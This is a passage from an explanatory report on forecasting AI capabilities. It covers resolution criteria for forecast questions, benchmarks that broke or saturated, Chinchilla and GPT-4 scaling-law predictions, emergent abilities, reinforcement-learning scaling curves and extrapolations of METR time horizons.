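But over three years, the staff could raise their standards as models improve, or one lucky design among thousands could be enough for a "yes". A "no" also wouldn't show how close the models had come. A better question would be whether at least 20 of 100 designs will pass, with judges who don't know which designs came from people.

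Outcomes in real work are closest to what most users of a forecast care about. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

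A series like this can stay informative for years because the work doesn't have a fixed maximum difficulty. But as agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder tasks, which could keep the success rate level. The company also decides what to publish and how to calculate it. OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports.

Naam uses figures of this kind to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models do at work. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about nine minutes on real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough because he adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and because METR didn't measure the ECI-based horizons. He also notes that specialists may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. Even correcting for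 a tenfold difference would leave the ECI-based horizons three to four times as long. A forecast of METR's figure therefore shouldn't be used as a forecast about research at OpenAI.

Money is another possible unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents are cheaper than people only below that budget. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each one percent of extra speed. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure has no maximum score, but the estimate of what people spend is very uncertain. That amount may also rise as contestants, who have already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, run out of easy improvements.

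### How questions break

Even a well-chosen quantity can become impossible to score, and this happened in several ways in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent in one with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between developers, but a question about "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" would have had two defensible answers 37 points apart. The best score had been about 0.5 percent in March, so a low starting score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last three years.

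Sometimes the organisers change the tasks. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI released version 2, which addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. A model could no longer solve 45 problems on the current set, even if someone had made a forecast about that number, and percentage scores on the old and new sets were not comparable. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set and that Epoch AI then declared it saturated.

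A benchmark can also contain faults that nobody notices for years. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so a forecaster can't simply add a correction to the old figures.

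A benchmark suite can saturate before the forecast date. Think Fast measured time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and its median forecast was that these could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts that model between 8 minutes and an hour. The model scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, and the researchers had to add ten made-up benchmarks with longer tasks to get even this rough estimate. The estimate is good enough to show that the model has probably passed 7 minutes, but too rough to score a forecast that put 50 percent of the probability between 20 and 30 minutes.

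### An audit of the public record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast capability milestones from public data but audited the data instead. He collected records up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight, meaning free to download), 12 benchmark versions, and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections.

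He found that the figures a forecaster would want to compare are rarely available for the same model. Of the 62 systems, 43 had a public estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in his sample. None of the open-weight systems had a METR horizon. The gaps depend on what developers choose to publish, so a forecaster can't treat them as random.

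Results from successive versions of a benchmark are also hard to combine into one series. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope of the new horizons against the old ones on logarithmic scales would have been 1. The measured slope was 1.206, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling on the old version corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, so joining the two series without adjustment would make progress appear to speed up because of the change in the test.

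For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, the slope was 0.98 or 1.98 depending on which scale he used for the scores. With six or seven models in each comparison, he could reliably detect a departure from a slope of 1 only if it was at least about 25 percent. Detecting a 10 percent departure would take roughly 23 to 31 models. Adding models to such comparisons later is hard. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) covers only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier version, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

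The remaining problem is that most of the evidence comes from one source. Of the audit's 71 quantitative results, 52 (73 percent) were METR time horizons. Costa measured the concentration by squaring each source's share of the results and adding the squares. The total was 0.542, equivalent to having 1.85 sources of equal size, although the audit listed 16. Any bias in METR's tasks would therefore affect most of the results.

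This last figure probably overstates the problem. The 52 results are METR's two readings, at 50 and 80 percent, for each of the 26 models. Counting one reading per model would lower METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58 percent. The audit is also a preprint by a single author who selected the systems himself, so its percentages don't describe the whole field. A different selection would change the numbers, but the compute figures that closed developers don't publish would still be missing.

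Costa recommends that a dated forecast state its target, the benchmark version and how it connects to earlier versions, and the exact model, harness, scoring method and computing budget. He also wants forecasters to disclose missing data and shared sources, and to decide in advance how they will test their method on past data.

### Resolution criteria for one three-year question

The forecaster must write the resolution criteria before anyone knows which answer a loophole would favour. The criteria below are for a question that opens on 1 January 2027: will METR publish an 80 percent time horizon of at least 160 hours for a publicly available model by 31 December 2029?

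| Point to settle | Rule |
|---|---|
| Yes | METR publishes a qualifying estimate of 160 hours or more while the question is open. A lower bound of 160 hours or more also counts. |
| No | No estimate meets the rule for "yes", and METR has published a qualifying estimate below 160 hours for at least one of the five public models with the highest ECI on 31 December 2029. |
| Public model | By the closing date, any adult in at least one country can download the model or pay to use it. Access for selected partners doesn't count. |
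| Task suite | METR's estimate comes from Time Horizon 1.1 or a later suite that METR presents as its successor. Estimates that others derive from the ECI don't count. |
| Harness and budget | METR chooses the harness, tools and limits. If it publishes several results for a model, its headline result counts. |
| Cheating | If METR gives different values for different ways of scoring cheating, the lowest value counts. |
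| Reliability | An estimate doesn't qualify if METR marks it as unreliable or outside the range of its suite. |
| Corrections | The values on METR's website on 31 January 2030 are final. If the site is down, the last archived copy counts. |
| Withdrawal or no answer | If METR withdraws the measure, closes, or publishes too little for a "yes" or "no", the UK AI Security Institute's results with METR's method take the place of METR's under the same rules. If these don't settle it, three judges whom the forecasters named at the start decide by 31 March 2030 whether a public model could complete 80 percent of 160-hour software tasks by the closing date. |
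| Void | The question is void if at least two judges find the evidence too weak to decide. |

The threshold of 160 hours, or four working weeks, is a compromise. Reaching it from 4 hours in early 2026 would take a little over five doublings. At four months per doubling, that would happen around the end of 2027, and at seven months, in spring 2029, so the answer would be "yes" at either pace. A threshold of 480 hours would distinguish the two paces, since the slower one would miss the deadline by a few months. But timing one person on one such task would cost $24,000 at $50 an hour, and METR would be less likely to have a usable measurement.

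The question has judges because voiding it whenever METR withdraws its measure would bias the result. An organisation is most likely to drop a test when models have become too good for it, which is when the answer would probably have been "yes".

Forecasters should also give a probability for "void". Someone who gives 60 percent to "yes", 25 to "no" and 15 to "void" is giving "yes" a 71 percent chance if the question gets an answer (60 divided by 85), and that is the figure to score. Before the question opens, it helps to have two people who didn't write the rules apply them to a few awkward cases. Given the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, both should arrive at 11 hours.

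## Predicting a model's abilities from its training compute

The most precise forecasts of a new model come from its developer, who wants to know what a large training run will produce before paying for it. The developer trains a series of small models with the same recipe, plots each model's result against the computing power it used, fits a curve to the points and extends it to the computing power planned for the new model. This method predicts the loss very well. It is less reliable for downstream performance, meaning a model's score on the tasks people care about, and it depends on the recipe staying the same.

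### The loss formula

The best-known curve comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They described the results with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five values come from fitting the formula to the small models. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no model can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as the amount of text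 grows.

The team concluded from these experiments that developers should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computing power as training Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

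The advice was good, but the fitted values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again:

| Value | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
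| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The DeepMind team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. They also rounded β to 0.28 in the paper, and the rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The early stop also made the published confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

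With the corrected values, the formula gives this loss for Chinchilla:

1.8172 + 482.01/(70 × 10⁹)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct next token. A loss of 1.974 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.974, or about 14 percent. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would need a hundred times the computing power to train. The formula predicts a loss of 1.886 for that model, or a typical probability of about 15 percent.

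The original values give 1.921 for Chinchilla and 1.806 for the larger model. The two fits differ by 0.08 for the larger model, nearly as much as the 0.09 improvement that the corrected fit gives for a hundredfold increase in computing power. For planning a training run, the original fit implies a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter and the corrected one about 20. The team used the lower ratio for Chinchilla because their two other methods of analysis had pointed to it.

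*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis further and confirmed its main advice. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, the training and the fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work. Errors also grow the further a scaling law is extrapolated. In four comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the range of the fitted models was three to seven times its error inside that range.

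### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most famous forecasts of this kind. OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It used a simpler formula, with training compute C as the only input:

L(C) = aC^b + c

OpenAI fitted this to models trained by the same method as GPT-4, with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

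The company also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, using the HumanEval benchmark. It measured the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) on each problem and averaged −ln(pass rate) over a group of problems. This average fell as training compute increased, roughly following a power law. A drop from 1.4 to 0.7 means the typical pass rate rises from about 25 to 50 percent. The forecast was based on small models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

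OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. It recorded its predictions before training ended. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to the report, predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The report doesn't state how large the errors were.

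The method also didn't cover the hardest kind of forecast, which is whether a model will gain a new ability. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It was therefore predicting how much better GPT-4 would be at something small models could already do occasionally. A new ability would have been most likely to appear in the 15 problems it left out.

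GPT-4 also reversed a trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find things that larger models do worse. Earlier models' scores had fallen as the models grew, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have wrongly predicted a lower score for GPT-4.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's approach to tests in which a model gets k attempts and needs only one success. The number of attempts changes how quickly results improve with training compute, so a forecast of a pass rate is incomplete unless it specifies k. As k increases, the exponent in the fitted formula rises from 0.121 to 0.375. A tenfold increase in compute removes about 24 percent of the error that training can remove at the lower exponent and about 58 percent at the higher one.

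### Why a good forecast of the loss can give a bad forecast of the score

It takes several calculations to get from what a scaling law predicts well to the published score on a multiple-choice test. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces a model's answers through each one.

The calculation starts from the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. Exponentiating this gives the probability. The tester then keeps only the answers on offer and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The model gets one point if the correct answer has the highest probability and none otherwise.

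The last two steps depend on the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Here are the probabilities that two invented models might give to the options of one question:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4% | 8% |
| Wrong answer A | 2% | 12% |
| Wrong answer B | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong answer C | 2% | 2% |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 40% | 33% |
| Points | 1 | 0 |

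The larger model is twice as likely to write the correct answer, but it is marked wrong because it has also become more likely to write answer A. Correctly predicting the 8 percent would therefore not have been enough to predict the score.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and most families included versions saved at different points in training. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores tracked training compute. On the ARC-Challenge science test, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the available options, that share fell to about 40 percent. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The three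 scores ranked similarly across benchmarks, model families and ways of measuring correlation.

Giving partial credit, as the Brier score does, didn't solve the problem, because the score still depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong answers. Adding more questions doesn't necessarily help either, because shifts between wrong answers don't cancel out the way random measurement errors do. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong answer to each question. These probabilities tend to rise with training compute too, but for any given probability of the correct answer they can differ by several orders of magnitude.

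The study measured correlations, so a forecaster can't use it to decide how many points to allow for error. Its models were also small, but the same arithmetic applies to a model of any size. That arithmetic also helps explain why OpenAI predicted HumanEval results well, since the model writes a program in that test and there are no wrong options to compete with the right one.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

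Many tests without answer options count a task as solved only if the model gets every step right, so the score can stay near zero while the model improves. This effect is central to the dispute over emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, summarise the debate over whether small models can be used to predict the abilities of larger ones. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that many abilities are emergent and that researchers can't easily predict them from small models. Others, including Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, replied that the apparent jumps in ability can come from the choice of metric or from having too little data to see a gradual rise.

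Imagine a task with 30 steps, all of which have to succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the model completes the task with probability p³⁰:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 55% |
| 99% | 74% |

As the model's accuracy on single steps rises steadily from 90 to 99 percent, it goes from almost always failing whole tasks to usually completing them. Both measurements are correct, but success on whole tasks is what matters to a person who wants the task done, so the new ability is no less important because accuracy on single steps grew gradually.

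Testers can sometimes detect the gradual improvement early enough to help forecasters, either by scoring the steps separately or by running a very large number of attempts. If a model is 80 percent reliable on each step, a tester would need about 2,400 attempts at the whole task to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. On a benchmark that allows ten attempts, that model would almost certainly score zero, and a somewhat better one usually would too.

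The example also makes the forecast look easier than it is. Real steps differ in difficulty, and if the model can't do one of them at all, the score stays at zero however reliable the others become. But a model that notices and fixes its mistakes will do better than the table suggests. Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites research in which some improvements stayed abrupt under other metrics. In later work on multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer also found that a smoother metric was not enough to make scores predictable.

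### Better ways to get from compute to scores

Averaging over many tasks often makes scores easier to predict. A 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, found clearer trends in the average of dozens of benchmarks than in single ones. If forecasts for 25 tasks were each typically off by 10 points, and the errors were independent, the forecast of the average would be off by about 2 points. In practice the errors are partly shared, since a change in the training data can affect many tasks at once. A forecast of the average also doesn't help someone who needs to know about one ability, such as finding security holes.

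Other researchers split the forecast in two. They first predict a loss from training compute, then use small models to work out which score goes with which loss. In a common version of the second step,

score = a·e^(c·x) + b

where x is the loss on a chosen reference text and a, b and c come from the fit. The team behind Meta's Llama 3 used the loss on the task itself as the intermediate quantity. The split helps because models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, whatever their size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that one group found this to hold across changes in scale, architecture and even the way of dividing text into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same.

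But developers do change the data, and when they do, the choice of reference text can determine the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. The models trained on RedPajama reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 did when it was measured on programming languages. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

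If small models score no better than chance on a task, forecasters have no curve to extend. In 2024, Snell and colleagues proposed detecting an ability early by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. A model that could only guess before may then start to succeed, which gives forecasters the early part of a curve. Forecasters still have to estimate how much sooner the ability appears with fine-tuning than without it.

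Ruan and colleagues avoid training any models. They collected the scores of 77 existing base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Most of the differences between models came down to a few underlying factors. One general factor accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three factors together for about 97 percent. Within each family, a factor S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

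S = θ log(C) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some training recipes produce more ability from the same computing power. An S-shaped curve then relates the factors to the score on a harder task. Since this curve is meant to apply to all families, a forecaster can fit it to dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family.

The researchers fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and tested them on the 30 trained with more. They included tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words, and lowered the compute limit for arithmetic because too many of the weaker models could already do it. The predictions were close, and much more accurate than those based on training compute alone. In a separate test, the researchers predicted GPT-4's results on two benchmarks for AI agents from models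 that scored at least 10 points lower. They could also predict how much a stronger model would gain from chain-of-thought reasoning, though nobody could have made that prediction before the technique was discovered.

They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas still predicted the models' abilities well. This is better evidence than a test on old data, though four months is a short time.

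The factors in these forecasts come from a model's scores on standard benchmarks, so the researchers needed GPT-4's scores on them to predict its results as an agent. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict its benchmark scores, or guess how efficiently its model family will use computing power. The method is most useful for turning a forecast of general ability into a forecast for a particular task.

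### How often the curves fail

The strongest-sounding evidence that performance on single tasks can't be predicted comes from a 2022 blog post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* It used results from Google's PaLM, which came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, to test whether the tasks that improved most between the two smaller versions also improved most between the two larger ones. The R² was 0.04, so the earlier gains explained only 4 percent of the variation in the later ones. Results for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were similar.

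Several commenters objected that two successive gains are a poor basis for a curve. Some tasks have few questions, and each version of a model is a single training run, so luck affects every score. Luck in the middle score also pushes the correlation down. Suppose a task's true scores are 40, 50 and 60 percent, but the middle model gets 55 by chance. The gains then appear to be 15 and 5 points instead of 10 and 10. The correlation can therefore be near zero even if rates of improvement persist to some extent. The author replied that the result for Gopher stayed the same on a scale that corrects for scores near zero or 100 percent. Even so, the test involves predicting each gain from the one before, which is harder than fitting a curve to many models. The result is a good reason not to assume that the fastest-improving task will keep improving fastest.

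Lourie and colleagues examined whole curves for 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved in the smooth, predictable way that the usual formulas assume. On the others, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, varied too much or showed no trend. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another study, and three of these had visibly different trends there. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which had presented the questions differently.

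The 39 percent comes from a single set of experiments, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. A task whose scores jump might still follow a curve that a better formula could describe. Some trends may also be missing for a simple reason, as in one case where the models were too similar in loss for any trend to show. But these were well-known benchmarks, so a forecaster can't treat irregular tasks as rare exceptions. It makes sense to plot the small models' scores for the exact task and test conditions, and to use a curve only if one is visible.

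### Reinforcement learning

All these laws start from pretraining, but reinforcement learning now accounts for a growing part of what models can do. Its results level off because no model can pass more than 100 percent of its tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the pass rate R after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute with an S-shaped curve. With R₀ for the pass rate at the start, M for the ceiling, H for the amount of compute that achieves half the possible gain and s for the steepness, it is

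R(C) = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^s)

The study, done largely at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). In the largest experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the results up to 100,000. The model's later scores followed the prediction closely. A larger model's scores also closely followed the prediction when the researchers extended its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. From three repetitions of a smaller run, they estimated that the uncertainty in the ceiling was about 2 percentage points either way.

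This extrapolation is much shorter than in pretraining. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute, while Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to roughly two or three times the compute they had already used on the same run. The later part of such a run can also be easy to predict, because the curve flattens. In an invented run with a starting pass rate of 30 percent, a ceiling of 61 percent, a halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours and s = 1, going from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds only 2.3 points, so a forecast of no change would be nearly right.

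The form of the curve becomes important further out. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which adds the same number of points each time compute doubles. Both fitted the observed results almost perfectly. For the invented run, a straight line that touches the S-curve at its halfway point gives these forecasts:

| Compute | Pass rate on the S-curve | Pass rate on the straight line |
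|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 20,000 GPU-hours | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| 100,000 GPU-hours | 58.2% | 63.3% |
| 1,000,000 GPU-hours | 60.7% | 81.2% |

Results up to 20,000 GPU-hours aren't enough to choose between the two curves, which are 20 points apart at a million GPU-hours. In the study's experiments, forecasts up to twice the observed compute were highly reliable for mathematics and for the average of all tasks, but more erratic for coding and planning, which are closer to the work that most people want agents to do.

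Changes to the training method can matter more than additional compute. In an early experiment by Khatri and colleagues, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling on the model's performance from 52 to 61 percent. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings than the alternatives. The curves describe performance on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, and scores on other tests don't always improve too. When the researchers updated the model after smaller batches of problems, its scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early while its score on the held-out problems continued to improve.

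### How far ahead the method reaches

A developer can use these methods to make a useful forecast for its next model if it keeps the recipe mostly the same. Suppose it predicts from small runs that the model will score 40 percent on a programming test after pretraining, give or take 4 points, and post-training raised the scores of its last few models by 20 to 35 points. The released model should then score between 56 and 79 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from post-training, so a better scaling law for the loss would hardly narrow the range.

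People outside the company often know neither the details of the recipe nor the training compute, and OpenAI withheld both for GPT-4. One outsider used scaling laws to forecast GPT-4 before its release and later reviewed the forecast in *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*. The author thought the approach's biggest weakness was that it ignored advances in method, such as GPT-4's ability to take images as input.

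This weakness becomes decisive over three years, because developers will probably change their data, post-training and harnesses several times, and each change can alter the curve. A forecaster who knew exactly how much computing power a company would have in 2029 would still not know which curve to use. The losses may not be comparable either, since a model trained on different text has a different E.

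A scaling law can still provide a low estimate for a date that far away. It shows roughly what today's recipe would achieve with more computing power. Companies mostly adopt new recipes because they work better, so the best model in three years should usually beat that estimate. A forecaster needs the record of past scores over time to judge by how much, because that record already includes the effect of new recipes.

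## Extending trends in measured performance

The simplest way to forecast from past scores is to fit a line to them and extend it. The forecast will be about right if new data and training methods keep raising scores at the same pace.

A forecaster has to choose which models to include, convert their scores to a scale on which progress is roughly even, decide how far back to look, pick a curve, estimate the likely error and test the method on past data. How far back the forecaster looks can change a three-year forecast a hundredfold.

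### Picking the models

The series should contain only models that set a record when they came out. Companies also release small, cheap models, which would lower the trend line even though they don't affect how good the best model is. Of the 14 models that METR had measured on Time Horizon 1.1 by January 2026, 11 had set a record.

METR warns readers not to treat its list of models as complete, and in May 2026 the list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a missing model would have set a record, the next record on the list looks like a bigger jump than it was.

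A trend should use scores from a single version of a test because switching versions can look like faster progress, as Costa's comparison showed. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time for the time horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

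### Turning percentages into log-odds

A straight line fitted to percentage scores on a benchmark eventually passes 100 percent, which is impossible. Percentages also distort the pace of progress, because most benchmarks have some very easy tasks, some very hard ones and many in between. A steadily improving model therefore gains points slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

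Forecasters correct for this by converting each score p, written as a fraction, to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, the number of tasks the model solves for each one it fails. Going from 2 to 4 percent of tasks solved roughly doubles the odds. The same step on the log-odds scale takes a model from 10 to about 18 percent, from 50 to about 67 percent, or from 90 to about 95 percent.

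Suppose the best score on an invented benchmark was 20 percent at the start of 2025 and 50 percent a year later. The odds rose from 0.25 to 1, so they quadrupled. Continuing each kind of line gives:

| Start of year | Straight line through percentages | Straight line through log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 80% | 80% |
| 2028 | 110% | 94% |
| 2029 | 140% | 98% |

The two methods agree a year ahead and disagree from then on.

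Some benchmarks need an adjustment before the conversion. On MMLU, the usable range runs from 25 percent, the score for guessing, to about 93 percent. A forecaster can subtract 25 from the score and divide by 68, the width of that range. A score of 60 then becomes 51 percent, or about halfway up the usable range.

Very low scores are a poor basis for such a line. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is one extra task, which could be luck, but on the log-odds scale it is as large as a rise from 50 to 67 percent. The log-odds of a zero score are undefined. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, found that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

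Time horizons have no maximum, so forecasters take the ordinary logarithm instead. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles in a fixed number of days.

### A worked example with METR's doubling times

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR's table of January 2026 puts Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, at 320 minutes. There are 402 days from then to the end of 2026. METR gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go:

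| Data since | Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.0 | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 3.1 | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.5 | 124 hours |

All three come from the same organisation and use the same method, but the longest series combines two versions of the test because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023.

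The gap between them grows with distance:

| Data since | One year after Opus 4.5 | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19 hours | 70 hours | 250 hours |
| 2023 | 37 hours | 260 hours | 1,800 hours |
| 2024 | 93 hours | 1,600 hours | 28,000 hours |

Forecasts from the fastest and slowest fits differ by a factor of about 5 after one year, 23 after two and 110 after three. At 2,000 working hours a year, the three-year forecasts range from about six weeks to 14 years of work.

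The starting value is also uncertain. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a 4-fold range. This uncertainty matters almost as much as the choice of window in a one-year forecast, but far less in a three-year forecast, because an error in the starting value multiplies every later value by the same factor, while an error in the doubling time compounds.

The table also predates METR's March 2026 correction, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. If Opus 4.5's horizon shrank by the full 20 percent, the forecasts for the end of 2026 would fall to about 18, 36 and 99 hours. According to METR, the mistake had also made weak models' horizons too short, so fixing it makes the trend a little less steep. The doubling times in the table are therefore probably slightly too short.

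The next records were above most of these lines. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, the three fits gave about 7, 8 and 9 hours, and METR measured 12. But without the publicly available tasks, METR's estimate for that model drops to 7 hours and 11 minutes, which is on the slowest line. On 8 May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an estimate of "at least 16 hours", the fits gave about 10, 13 and 19 hours. That result counts against the two slower lines, though METR considers its measurements in this range unreliable.

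### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to support a three-year trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a series that can run for longer. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

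score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This method applies the log-odds transformation to every benchmark at once. The log-odds of a model's score equal α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is low when the benchmark's tasks differ widely in difficulty.

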